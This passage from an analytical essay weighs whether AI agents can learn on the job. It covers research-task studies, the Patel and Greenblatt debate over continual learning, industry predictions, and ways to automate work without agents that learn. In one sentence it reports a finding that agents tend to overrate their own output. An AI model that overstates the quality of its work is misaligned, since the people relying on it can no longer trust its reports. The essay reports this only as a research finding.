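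Studies of research work have the same limitation. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate its jobs. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), had agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did the engineering well, so a general inability to use tools doesn't explain why the original authors rejected both results. The agents may have had poor research judgement, or they may have lacked what the original authors had learned while working on the same questions. Two cases are also too few to generalise from.

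Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* comes closer to isolating the effect of context by comparing the Remote Labor Index with GDPval, an OpenAI test that covers 44 occupations. In GDPval, human graders preferred the work of Claude Opus 4.1 to a professional's in 47% of cases. Windfall Trust points out that GDPval gives detailed instructions, whereas freelancers' briefs leave out a lot. Missing information could explain part of the gap between 47% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. But the freelance projects also involve video, audio and 3D models, so the tools they require could explain just as much.

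Trinh and colleagues used a cleaner method, running the same tasks with and without necessary facts supplied. Their agents solved far fewer tasks when they had to ask for those facts, which shows that missing context can be a leading cause of failure. But the agents could have learned each fact by asking one good question, so the experiment doesn't cover the kind of knowledge that takes an accountant months to learn.

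Patel also argues from revenue, estimating in December 2025 that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude below what knowledge workers earn. He doesn't think slow adoption of new technology explains the gap, because companies hire people all the time and an agent should be easier to bring in than a person. It could read a company's entire chat archive in minutes. If he is right about adoption, agents must lack something important, but the revenue figures don't show whether that is learning, reasoning or the ability to use a spreadsheet.

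### Whether agents can build up context

Greenblatt also argues that agents could learn what Patel wants to teach them. He thinks simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would solve the podcast tasks, but that nobody has yet turned this into an easy-to-use product. In his view, people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting. AI systems could do the same, but current ones are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt. He considers these differences of degree and expects both to shrink.

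Patel answers with the macrophage example, and the disagreement depends on how much each small training program costs. Suppose the biologist spends 100 minutes a week on her slides and her time costs $40 an hour. A $2,000 program to do this work would pay for itself in seven months. For a task that takes her five minutes a week, it would need more than eleven years, and the lab would have changed its methods long before then. But if an agent could build the program for that five-minute task itself for $20, the program would pay for itself in six weeks. Greenblatt could therefore turn out to be right about a hundred small tasks that cost too much to be worth training for today. The agent would still have to tell whether its training had worked, and the Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own output.

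Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, sees no need for AI to learn the way people do. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he argues that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the current path of progress. He expects scaling up existing systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. On this view, an agent with enough context and a strong enough model could study its history before each task and act as though it had learned from it.

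One reply is that a longer history provides more evidence but no new ideas. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, an online essay, compares a model that reads its context to someone choosing among explanations they already have. If the right explanation isn't among them, a larger context won't help. This objection is serious for scientific discovery but weaker for much professional work. When a client treats an employee as a contractor, the accountant only needs to notice that a familiar concept applies. Lambert's approach could work for that if the relevant history fits in the context window, but at the moment only about half a day of the tax agent's history would fit.

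The startup Engram is trying another route. Its founders said in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that they want to train a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that the model knows the company the way an employee of several years does. This is a plan from a company seeking customers, and it faces the problems of forgetting and scarce data described earlier.

### Predictions of an early solution

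Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer, which reports both remarks, also quotes Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning. Liu says that an AI system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was solving, and add the new information without overwriting old memories.

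As of early December 2026, no product described here does all of this. Anthropic's dreaming service revises only an agent's notes, while Cursor's weight updates depend on rewards its developers design and on feedback from many users. The newest models do little to change this. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents Fable 5.2 as better at coding, reasoning and vision. In *AI #197*, Zvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model and finds it more intelligent but less useful in many ways.

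Douglas's prediction has failed if "satisfying" means that an agent improves over six months as an employee would. It holds up better on a looser reading, since Opus 5.5 used its memory to close about half the gap to a perfect score on Anthropic's database questions. Patel's forecast was closer. In December 2025, he expected companies to release something in 2026 that counted as progress on continual learning but fell well short of human level.

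Douglas and his colleague Trenton Bricken also told Patel in 2025 that they expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026, able to act on an instruction like "Go do my taxes". In late November, the best published result was full completion of about 42% of long computer tasks, which isn't reliable. Douglas was more accurate in predicting that robotics would start working much faster than people expected. Hinchcliffe reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% in a simulated test of two-armed robots, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra, though Anthropic ran the test itself.

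Others think the solution will come suddenly. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, put the chance of flexible learning arriving by the end of 2028 at 50%. He expects AI to automate programming and then AI research, producing within months ideas that would otherwise take until 2032. Patel finds it implausible that an automated researcher could solve this problem while lacking a child's ability to learn. But designing a learning algorithm may suit current models, because a researcher can test a new algorithm by running it, without waiting for a decision from a judge or a tax authority.

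### Whether general ability can replace context

Some critics accept that agents learn poorly but deny that this matters much. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, thinks that language models would still be transformative without continual learning, even at roughly the level of capability they had already reached.

Results from the *Slay the Spire* card games give some support to the idea that ability can replace experience. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro won only two more games out of ten of *Slay the Spire 2* when it had saved advice. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models now win over 90% of runs of *Slay the Spire* at the lowest difficulty, whereas six months earlier the best models struggled to win at all. The tests differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but better models seem to have raised win rates far more than saved advice did.

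The game has the same rules for everyone, though, so a developer can prepare a model for it. An agent can't work out from general ability alone that the restaurant group closes its books in June or that the deputy really controls the budget, but a more capable agent can find such things out sooner. It might ask the office manager about the list of late filers on its first day and recognise an evasive client after two emails instead of twenty. If models keep improving at this, the six months could shrink to a few weeks, and an agent with good notes might be useful for most of the year. Patel's argument is strongest for knowledge that even the cleverest learner can gain only through long experience of one place.

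### Ways to automate work without an agent that learns

Companies may not have to wait for better learning, because they can train a specialist model for each profession in advance, as Patel now accepts. This works well for preparing simple individual tax returns, because the same rules apply to millions of people. If the training costs $50 million and the model handles a billion sessions, the cost is 5 cents per session. It works badly for replacing an in-house lawyer, because much of her value lies in knowing what her company has promised, to whom, and which risks its directors will accept. If only 2,000 sessions a year needed that knowledge, the same training would cost $25,000 per session in its first year.

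Another option is to redesign a job as a series of short, documented tasks that each include all the necessary context. Translating product manuals suits this approach because a company can supply a glossary and a style guide with every page. Freelance markets suggest that this kind of work is automated first. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that Upwork's managers acknowledged in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. In 2025, postings fell by 32% for writing and 20% for translation. Entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. AI may not be responsible for all of these declines, since a weak economy would also reduce postings.

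Fraud investigation is much harder to divide among agents. The accountant became suspicious of a cash business because its sales fell while its purchases held steady. If one agent checks the sales and another checks the purchases, each sees plausible figures. The company could instruct an agent to compare them, but only after someone had thought to do so.

People can also keep the context while agents carry out the work. If agents take over a share a of a person's hours, and briefing and checking them takes up a share c, that person can handle

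1 / (1 − a + c)

times as much work. A tax partner who hands over 70% of her hours and spends 10% on supervision can serve 2.5 times as many clients. For a psychotherapist, agents might take over the notes and invoices, or 15% of the hours, with 3% for checking. The result is only 1.14, because the therapist uses her knowledge of the patient in the conversation itself and can't hand that part over.

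Huxiu describes an experienced marketing consultant who used AI to double her number of clients and raised her hourly rate by 20%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, also finds larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. If experienced professionals use AI to serve more clients, many jobs can disappear without the profession being automated. This arrangement may be hard to sustain. The tax accountant learned to judge discrepancies by preparing the ordinary returns that agents would now take over, and a firm that stops hiring beginners will eventually run out of partners who know the clients.

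Finally, if many copies of an agent share what they learn, each copy still has to learn on the job, but much less. Suppose an unusual tax problem comes up once in 10,000 returns. An accountant who prepares 400 returns a year meets it about once in 25 years, while 1,000 agents that each prepare 400 together meet it about 40 times a year. Patel expects the first thousand agents in a field to learn a great deal and the next thousand much less. Sharing suits customer support for a widely used program, because thousands of users have the same problem and the company soon finds out which answer worked. Lawyers who negotiate mergers gain far less from shared lessons, because their most useful knowledge often concerns a single buyer and is confidential.
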